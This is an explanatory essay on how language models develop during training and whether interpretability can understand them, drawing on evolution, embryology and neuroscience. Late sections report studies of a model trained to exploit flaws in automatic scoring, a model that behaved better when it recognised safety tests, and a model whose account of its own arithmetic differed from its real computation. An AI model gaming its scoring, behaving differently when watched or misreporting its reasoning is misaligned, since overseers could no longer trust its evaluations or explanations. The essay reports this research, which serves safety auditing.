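Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed transformers of many sizes through training. They measured learning from context by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a passage than on the 50th. The difference started below 0.15, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one.

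Induction heads formed in the same window, which lasts for 1 or 2 per cent of training in large models. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, has a small bump there. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

Evidence besides timing also links the circuit to the jump in learning from context. One-layer models can't build the circuit, and they show neither the bump nor the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads destroyed nearly all learning from context. The evidence for large models was weaker, because the team had only about fifteen checkpoints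 per run and didn't test removing the heads. Some broader change, such as learning to combine layers, might explain both the heads and the jump.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network trained on a small artificial task. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in its prompt, and then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction circuits formed. Early in training, attention heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answer, but by the end the network no longer needed that contribution. Human embryos likewise form simpler kidneys that disappear once the permanent pair has developed.

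### Jumps that come from the measure

Some improvements look sudden only because of how a test is scored, while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a test counts a five-digit sum as correct only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time will get about 3 per cent of the sums right. At 80 per cent per digit, it will get 33 per cent right, and at 95 per cent, 77 per cent.

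Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported leaps between smaller and larger models came from how answers were scored. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size. The same scoring problem affects comparisons between checkpoints of one model.

The induction jump is harder to explain as an artifact of measurement. Olsson and colleagues still saw it when they measured at other positions in the text, and the bump appears in the loss itself, which has no pass/fail threshold.

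Some circuits form gradually. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a model with a billion weights learned to match nested brackets. It learned gradually over the 154 available checkpoints, and at the end it chose the correct closing bracket only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Stages as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity

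*Developmental interpretability* studies networks by following how their structure forms. Much of this work uses *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning. The theory starts from the fact that some of a trained network's weights can often change without affecting its loss.

To measure this freedom, imagine all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and then make $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller. If the loss rises with the square of a weight's movement, the permitted range shrinks to a tenth. If it rises with the fourth power, the range shrinks only to about a third, and if the weight has no effect, the range doesn't shrink at all. For many weights together, the volume of permitted settings follows roughly

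$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. In simple cases, each weight adds a half, a quarter or nothing to it, corresponding to the three examples. A low $\lambda$ therefore means a simple solution whose weights can vary a lot, while a high $\lambda$ means many weights must be set precisely.

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which weighs up all possible settings in the light of the data. With $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

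$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a $\lambda$ of 20 instead of 10. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution gains 10 points for accuracy and loses 69 for complexity, so the simple one wins. With 10,000 examples it gains 100 and loses 92. The preference switches at around 9,100 examples, although nothing about the data has changed abruptly.

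Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about three million weights. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing. Most of the resulting stages matched changes that they could identify by other means:

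| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which piece of text tends to follow another |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous piece began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and learning from context improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | No major change identified |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in attention or output. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore follow slow preparation inside the network.

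The theory explains these stages only by analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. Hoogland and colleagues also observed periods in which $\lambda$ fell, meaning that the network became simpler. They say no current theory of network development accounts for this. They have not yet shown that changes in $\lambda$ cause changes in structure.

The method is also hard to apply to larger models. Ji and colleagues found that, at the scale of a billion weights, the usual estimate shifts each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes weight settings close to the model's own. They used smaller shifts and compared how tightly training had constrained each part with how much removing that part mattered. Changes in a simple measure of constraint correlated with changes in importance, typically at 0.51, but this mostly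 reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure is a poor guide to which particular circuit is forming.

### An embryology of a language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied a method from developmental biology to the same small model. Biologists record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell of an embryo, then draw a map that places cells with similar activity close together. Wang and colleagues replaced the cells with 260,000 pieces of text in context and the genes with the model's 16 attention heads.

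The researchers calculated a number called a *susceptibility* for each piece of text and each head. They made many small changes to the head's weights and checked whether the changes that most harmed the model overall also did unusual harm to its prediction of that text. If so, the head helps predict the text, but if those changes tended to make the text more likely, the head works against it. Each piece of text has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which the mapping program reduces to a point in a picture.

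The researchers drew the map at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. It is long and thin, with text that most heads promote at one end and text that most heads suppress at the other. At step 900, different kinds of text were mixed together along its length. By step 17,500 they formed bands, and the shape had thickened because text that continues a repeated pattern had separated from the rest. This separation gave a new way to see the induction circuit.

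The map also showed a fin that nobody had known to look for. It began as a group of blank spaces that had broken away from the main shape by step 9,000 and later rejoined it. Each of these spaces followed other spaces, and those further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, though nobody has worked out how. This skill was probably more useful here than it would be in other models, because the software that splits the text produces many separate spaces.

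*Interpretability through two lenses* notes that the embryo-like picture attracted a lot of attention, but the likeness is the least informative part of the work. The shape is a map of the model's responses, and its head and tail don't correspond to parts of the network. The mapping program can distort large distances, and the fin disappears in a simpler plot of the three main directions of variation, though the thickening does appear in direct measurements. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to a 14-million-weight model, finds responses to hundreds of patterns, and reports that the structure persists across model sizes.

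### Replaying evolution in a flask

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Each day his group moved 1 per cent of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the food ran out. The group froze a sample every 500 generations and could revive it later. The experiment has continued for more than 75,000 generations.

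Much of the evolution was repeatable. All twelve populations came to grow faster on glucose, and their cells became larger. Mutations often occurred in the same genes in different populations, though usually at different places within the gene.

After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid all along. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present, and no other population has evolved the ability. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested in 2008 whether this was a rare mutation that could have happened at any time. They revived frozen ancestors of that population from many points in its history and let them evolve again. Citrate use evolved again in a few cases, but only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change must have made the decisive mutation possible or useful.

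In 2016 another group grew ordinary *E. coli* where citrate was almost the only food, and bacteria that could use it evolved in as few as 12 generations. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore depended on the conditions as well as on history. How contingent an outcome is depends on the environment, and for networks it may likewise depend on the training conditions.

### Repeating and branching a training run

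Researchers repeat a training run with a different *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Wang and colleagues compared four seeds of their small model. All four maps had the same general layout, including the fin, although in two runs the fin never separated from the main shape. Every run formed an induction circuit, but in different heads, with two induction heads in some runs and one in others.

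This resembles Lenski's experiment, where different mutations in the same gene produced the same improvement. But the contingency here is rather trivial, because the heads within a layer have the same design and the random initialization determines which one ends up with the function.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The models began to answer questions better than chance after about 1,000 steps in run after run, and their ability to represent grammar and meaning developed on a similar timetable. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers in accuracy, and both had suffered sudden spikes in their loss.

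Individual answers varied much more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between two runs with different random seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. The early peak probably occurs because the models use simple strategies, such as relying on how common each word is, that lead them to the same answers. Runs can therefore share a timetable and an average score but disagree about particular questions, much as identical twins have different fingerprints.

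**Branching** a training run is closer to Lenski's use of frozen samples. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained an image network partway, made two copies, and finished training them on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the copies' weights in various proportions. If all the mixtures worked about as well as the two trained copies, the copies had ended in the same valley of the loss.

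Mixtures of copies made before any training were no better than guessing for all but the smallest network. The mixtures began to work when the researchers made the copies after 3 per cent of training for a small network called ResNet-20, and after 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50. Because later copies had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the smaller networks with the full training time after the split, and got the same result.

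The order of the data thus affects which valley a network ends in, but only early in training. Different valleys may still contain the same solution. Two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights will still produce a network that performs badly. In 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of some wide image networks that had been trained separately, and the barrier between them disappeared.

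Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for early commitments in language models with 160 and 410 million weights. They identified features at seven checkpoints and matched them across checkpoints by the text that activated them. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. Of these, 73 per cent in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one were present after 1 per cent of training. Removing the lasting features from the larger model raised its loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for an equal number of similarly broad features that had not lasted.

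The early dates are partly a result of the definition. A feature had to be stable at four of the last six checkpoints, so one that formed in the second half of training could not qualify. The rate at which new features formed is better evidence that they form early. Stecher and colleagues found that it was about 40 times higher in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. They also recorded features disappearing, but that doesn't show that features displace one another like competing species, as Olah suggested they might.

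None of these studies describes a major ability, like citrate use, that one run acquired and the others never did. One likely reason is that gradient descent doesn't depend on rare mutations.

### Critical periods

In the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for up to three months. When they opened it, the kittens were nearly blind in that eye, and few neurons in the visual cortex still responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had little effect. Kittens therefore have a *critical period*, a time when missing experience does lasting damage.

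Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported something similar in image networks in 2019. They blurred the training pictures at first, as a cataract would, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted long enough, the network never reached normal accuracy, however long it trained on sharp pictures. A short period of blur did the most harm early in training. Turning the pictures upside down for a while had no lasting effect, presumably because upside-down pictures still contain the same fine edges.

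Critical periods have different mechanisms in brains and artificial networks. In mammals, the critical period opens as certain inhibitory neurons mature, and it closes partly because a mesh of molecules forms around neurons and limits further change. Dissolving that mesh in adult rats restores some lost flexibility. An artificial network has no such mesh, but Achille and colleagues found that training quickly builds strong connections suited to the first data, and that these connections then hardly change. They saw the effect even when the learning rate stayed constant.

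The two cases may still share a more general cause. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto found critical periods in 2023 even in networks whose layers only multiply and add. In these networks, sources of information compete, and one that gets ahead early can shut out the other. Competition also matters in kittens, since closing both eyes does less damage to the cortex's responses than closing one. Competition may explain why early experience has such a strong effect, while the molecular brake explains when the period ends in animals.

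### Which process fits

Training resembles the experience-driven development of a young brain more than it resembles evolution or the growth of an embryo. Its stages come in a repeatable order, as an embryo's do, but no genome determines that order. It seems to come mostly from the data and the architecture. Common word pairs are easier to learn than longer patterns, and changing the architecture can make the induction stage come earlier. Early training data also has lasting effects on a network, as early experience does on a kitten.

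Evolution is a reasonable guide to one thing, which is that slow, hidden preparation can come before a sudden new ability. It predicts badly wherever the outcome depends on one of these differences:

- Engineers fix the schedule. The runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied used a learning rate that rose briefly, then fell along a preset curve, and they stopped after exactly 143,000 steps. Some of the calm late in training is therefore the engineers' doing. A contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argued that evolution could have predicted the falling rate, because more complex organisms have lower mutation rates. But humans have a much higher rate per letter of DNA in each generation than *E. coli*, and in half of Lenski's populations the rate rose sharply.
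- A network is a single lineage. In one of Lenski's flasks, two types of bacteria have lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations. A single network can't split in this way.
- The objective comes from outside. Bacteria that ate citrate changed their own environment, since their numbers grew several-fold and they released by-products that others could eat. In pre-training, the network's own progress doesn't change the text or the loss. Another contributor to the same discussion therefore rejected a comparison between grokking and the bursts of change in the fossil record, because he attributed those bursts to changes in the task that organisms face, while grokking happens on a fixed one.

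## What the record of neuroscience suggests about understanding networks

If training resembles the way experience shapes a young brain, neuroscience is a natural basis for predicting how mechanistic interpretability will go, and its record suggests that progress will be slow. Neuroscientists have recorded from single nerve cells for about a century, and they still can't fully explain how any animal's brain produces its behaviour. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the field's largest conference, describes a tutorial on how to compare two sets of neural recordings, a basic question that researchers are still discussing.

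Neuroscientists may struggle to understand the brain because they have too little data. They can record only a small share of a mouse's neurons, and never under exactly the same conditions twice. If that were the only problem, interpretability researchers wouldn't face it, because they can collect as much data as they want from an artificial network. But neuroscience's methods might fail even with perfect data.

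### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

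Any student of electrical engineering knows what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods led to this description, though many of the results looked like those that neuroscientists report for brains:

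| Method | Result | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Force one transistor at a time to stay on | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and 186 for only one | The transistors form simple parts, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
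| Average the activity in each region | Regions had their own rhythms, as in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences appeared, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | The match was real but didn't show how the chip processes information |

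Disabling single transistors shows most clearly how such results can mislead. The test was whether the chip still drew a game's first frame. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong, but they belonged to general-purpose parts that only one game needed while starting up.

Interpretability researchers use methods that closely resemble several of these. They remove units, look for inputs that activate a unit, and search a network's activity for signals they recognise. Each method can produce a finding that is true of the network but explains as little as the match with the clock did.

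The chip is a misleading model of a network in one respect. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, which Jonas and Kording did not alter, so no transistor could have been specific to one game. A network's weights contain both the program and the machinery that runs it. So when researchers removed the induction heads from small models and the models could hardly learn from context any more, it was probably right to conclude that those heads were responsible for that learning.

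Jonas and Kording say it would have helped to isolate one computation at a time, to use analyses that look for a hierarchy of parts, and above all to have better theories. Someone who knew that processors contain adders, for example, could have searched for one. Jonas and Kording don't claim that brains or chips are beyond understanding.

### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

*C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, provides a similar warning from biology. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its connections in 1986, after tracing the neurons through thousands of electron microscope images. Jain and Lichtman (2026) call such a map, or *connectome*, the foundational blueprint of brain function. Biologists used the worm's connectome, and a laser that kills single cells, to work out which neurons make the worm back away from a gentle touch. But forty years after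 the map was published, nobody can use it to predict everything a worm will do.

Part of the reason is that the worm's wiring map shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. It also omits the chemicals neurons release that drift past the synapses and affect distant cells, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry worm and a fed one. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in worms' heads one at a time, and measured the effects on other neurons for more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not spread as expected from the anatomy, partly because some of them bypassed the synapses.

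A map becomes more useful when researchers also know what the circuit is for. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of part of a fruit fly's visual system, then set the unknown connection strengths by training the network with gradient descent to detect motion. Its units responded much as the corresponding neurons had in many earlier experiments. A good guess about the circuit's purpose made up for much of the missing information, as knowing about adders would have helped with the chip.

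### What networks allow that brains do not

Artificial networks have no missing information of this sort. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note, Olah listed the ways in which his work is easier than a neuroscientist's:

- He can record how every neuron responds to millions of pictures, without noise.
- He can read the sign and strength of every connection.
- He can remove, activate or rewire any part of the network.
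- He can build an input from scratch to activate a chosen neuron, which helps to show whether the neuron detects a dog's head or only fur.
- Other researchers can study exactly the same network. Many of them know unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

Olah also points out that the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, because the network reuses the same weights across the image. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Researchers can study each of the 1,000 individually, though language models are far too large for this.

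These advantages have already produced results that neuroscience can't match. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers understand part of a brain when they could replace it with an artificial part that does the same job. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues came close to meeting this standard for the curve detectors in an image network. They wrote a version of the circuit from scratch and spliced it into the network.

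But Jonas and Kording had nearly all the same advantages. They could record every transistor, alter any of them and repeat every run exactly, and they still didn't recover the chip's design. Complete access makes a hypothesis easy to test, but someone has to think of it first. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this gap between complete access and understanding as the field's central paradox.

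Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists at the 2026 conference. He said language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. That seems right, but failure to understand brains is weaker evidence that people can't understand networks. Neuroscience therefore gives a pessimistic starting estimate for interpretability, which evidence from networks should be able to shift.

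### From neurons to an attribution graph

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from the 2025 study by Batson and his colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first needed better units than neurons, since a polysemantic neuron is hard to label. The usual solution had been a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of the model they want to understand. Let $x$ be the list of activities in one layer. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list of features, $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$:

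$$f = \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

In the basic version, gradient descent sets the autoencoder's weights to make the following as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given input. If several neurons each respond to a mixture of computer code, Chinese and hemlock, the autoencoder may give each topic its own feature. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the rebuilding errors larger.

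An autoencoder only describes a layer's activity in terms of features. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, uses a related tool, the *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to reproduce what groups of neurons compute. Researchers can therefore replace the neurons with its features, creating a *replacement model*. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. They also copy how strongly the original model's attention heads draw on each position. With these held fixed, the input to any feature $j$ is a simple sum:

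$$h_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + \text{corrections and constants}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of an earlier feature and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its effect on $j$. With made-up numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and affects a feature that promotes the word "Austin" with a strength of 1.5, its contribution is 3. An *attribution graph* shows the active features as points and the contributions as arrows. Researchers remove the points and arrows that matter least, then manually group features with similar meanings.

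When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The model had apparently combined two steps of reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The team also gave the model a first line ending in "grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". Since language models produce one word at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

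The graph suggested that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. These features received input from features for the sound of "it" and contributed to the final word. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which helped set up a comparison with a rabbit.

This was still only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model. The researchers therefore tested it by changing activity in the original model:

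1. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".
2. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word when they did it at the line break, but not when they did it at other positions.
3. They added a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. One second line about a peaceful night became a line about a green meadow.

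These experiments are more informative than disabling transistors. Removing a part can show that a system needs it, but not what the part does, because a system can fail for many reasons. If replacing one planned word with another makes the model write a whole line that leads up to the new word, that shows what information the part carries, which no comparable test could have shown for a Donkey Kong transistor.

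The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their method. Their interventions hold activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some effects inside those layers agree with the graph automatically. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

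### A quarter of the prompts

Batson and his colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They published successful cases, which they warn are a biased sample. Their most consistent finding was that the model is complicated even when it does something simple.

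A success rate of a quarter is good for a new method, and much better than a neuroscientist could achieve with a person composing a poem. But it is far too low for a safety inspection that has to find whatever is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would find it one time in four. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7 per cent. An inspection that would find the mechanism 95 times in 100 would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. The team also says that failing to find problems using the present method would be very modest evidence of safety.

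The graphs can still reveal things that a model's own answers do not. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model learned to repeat such explanations from the many examples in its training text, and it learned this separately from how to add.

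Jonas and Kording knew how their chip worked, but researchers studying a language model usually have no known answer to check their findings against. They can create one by training a model to have a particular tendency. Anthropic researchers trained a model to favour responses that exploit certain flaws in automatic scoring, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model also acquired related habits that they hadn't rewarded directly, such as adding a rhyme after a poem about writing the poem. Suppressing the features associated with the flaws reduced the probability of that extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent.

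In a blind test with a model of this type, three of four teams discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data and failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data, so studying internal features doesn't fully explain their success.

### The case against explaining a model part by part

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, is much more pessimistic. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is not apparent from any one part. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes. In their view, researchers should start with larger patterns.

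Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to be fully explained in terms a person can keep in mind. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation captured everything the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation must therefore leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the omissions to include the unusual cases where safety problems often arise.

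Their size argument is convincing against a complete explanation but weaker against a partial one. The few-sentence account of the rhyme leaves out nearly everything about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it predicted what would happen when researchers changed the planned word. The comparison with weather is similarly limited, because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so averages lose little, whereas the features for "rabbit" and "green" have different effects.

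The objection about unusual cases is stronger, and past methods support it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe several that at first seemed to work:

- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's answer. Some hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the trained network with random values.
- One neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme. With a different collection of sentences, the theme disappeared.
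- A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, that were involved in one task. The explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

Inferring the BERT neuron's function from its activity is the same sort of mistake as inferring the transistor's function from its tuning to brightness. In both cases, the pattern held for the inputs the researchers used but did not show what the part was for.

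Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{x}_{\text{dishonest}}$$

They can then add the direction $v$ to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see whether the model becomes more or less honest. This can be useful even if nobody has explained the circuits involved, but someone must first decide to look for honesty. Batson and his colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test an existing idea. They defend their own method as a way to find mechanisms nobody had thought of, and say it often surprised them.

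### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most recent example was also the most damaging, because interpretability researchers had reported it themselves. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to use the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a simple probe trained directly on the model's activations did better.

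A probe has an advantage in this test because researchers train it on labelled examples of what they want to detect, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels. The result therefore doesn't show whether autoencoders help when researchers don't yet know what to look for. But it suggests that autoencoder features are not the natural parts of the model that many researchers had hoped for, because a good list of parts should have made an important property easy to find.

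Autoencoders also miss some of the activity a model needs to predict text. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million features on a layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The list of features also depends on the method. A larger autoencoder may divide one feature into several narrower ones, and neither version is obviously correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method also relies on the assumptions about directions and sparse activity that learning mechanics might one day test. They also argue that every explanation has some level of precision, which depends on its intended use. On this view, researchers who want to steer a model can accept a rougher explanation than those who want to guarantee its safety.

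### The principle of explanatory optimism

All this research assumes that networks contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of the relevant class of intelligent systems, given enough time and suitable aids. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and don't defend its truth, but they argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true.

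The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which models use but nobody can translate into human terms. A concept can be unfamiliar without being alien. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. The sample was small and chess is a narrow subject, but the experiment shows that people can learn at least some concepts from a machine that surpasses them.

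The principle could also be true without helping much. A small team designed the MOS 6502, so it is entirely understandable, but Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain it. Researchers can understand a system only if an explanation exists and they have a way to find it in a reasonable time.

### More modest aims

Interpretability researchers concede many of these points. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes at length what the field can't yet do. Batson co-wrote it, as did Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team. In May 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI systems, and that developers should use it as one safeguard among several.

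His team went further that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, replacing complete reverse engineering as its main aim with work on specific safety problems. The team wrote that researchers should choose a task on which they can measure progress and try the simplest method first, even if that only means reading the model's written reasoning. This answers much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about the field's record, since researchers can now more easily notice and drop a method that doesn't beat a simple alternative.

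Anthropic has moved partly in the same direction. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised safety tests as tests. Suppressing these signs made the model misbehave somewhat more often, which suggested that its good results depended partly on recognising the tests. In 2026 other Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity for emotion concepts such as calm and anxiety, and could change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* classes this work as the psychology of the machine. It resembles what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended because it concerns whole concepts rather than wiring.

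The larger ambition remains, however. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and his company aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scanner shows which areas of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison favours their approach.

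### What would show the forecast to be wrong

The record of neuroscience suggests that researchers will keep collecting true findings about networks without being able to combine them into an account of what a model will do. More explanations of single behaviors, such as how a model plans a rhyme, can't refute this, because neuroscience also has good explanations of particular circuits, such as the one behind the worm's response to touch. Better evidence would come from cases that researchers did not choose for their success.

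The researchers could draw prompts at random, use the graphs to predict the effect of each intervention, and count how often they were right. That score would be harder to inflate than the present figure of about a quarter, which measures the researchers' own satisfaction. If the score rose steadily from one method to the next, interpretability would be making a kind of progress that the study of the worm has not made in forty years.

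A stricter test is to replace part of a network with components whose workings researchers can explain. Cammarata and colleagues did this for one circuit in an image network. If researchers could do the same for a substantial part of a language model, and the model still predicted text almost as well, they would meet Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding that part. The drop in performance when GPT-4's autoencoder was substituted into the model shows how far researchers were from this in 2024, and they would also have had to explain the autoencoder's 16 million features.

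For safety, the most useful test is to plant many different faults in models and ask teams to find them without telling them what the faults are. Some teams should have access to the internals, and others should see only the model's behaviour. If the first group consistently finds faults that the second misses, and can do so in new models without years of extra work, then neuroscience is a poor guide to understanding networks. If simple probes and behavioural tests do just as well, the forecast based on neuroscience will look right, even if researchers have labelled many features.
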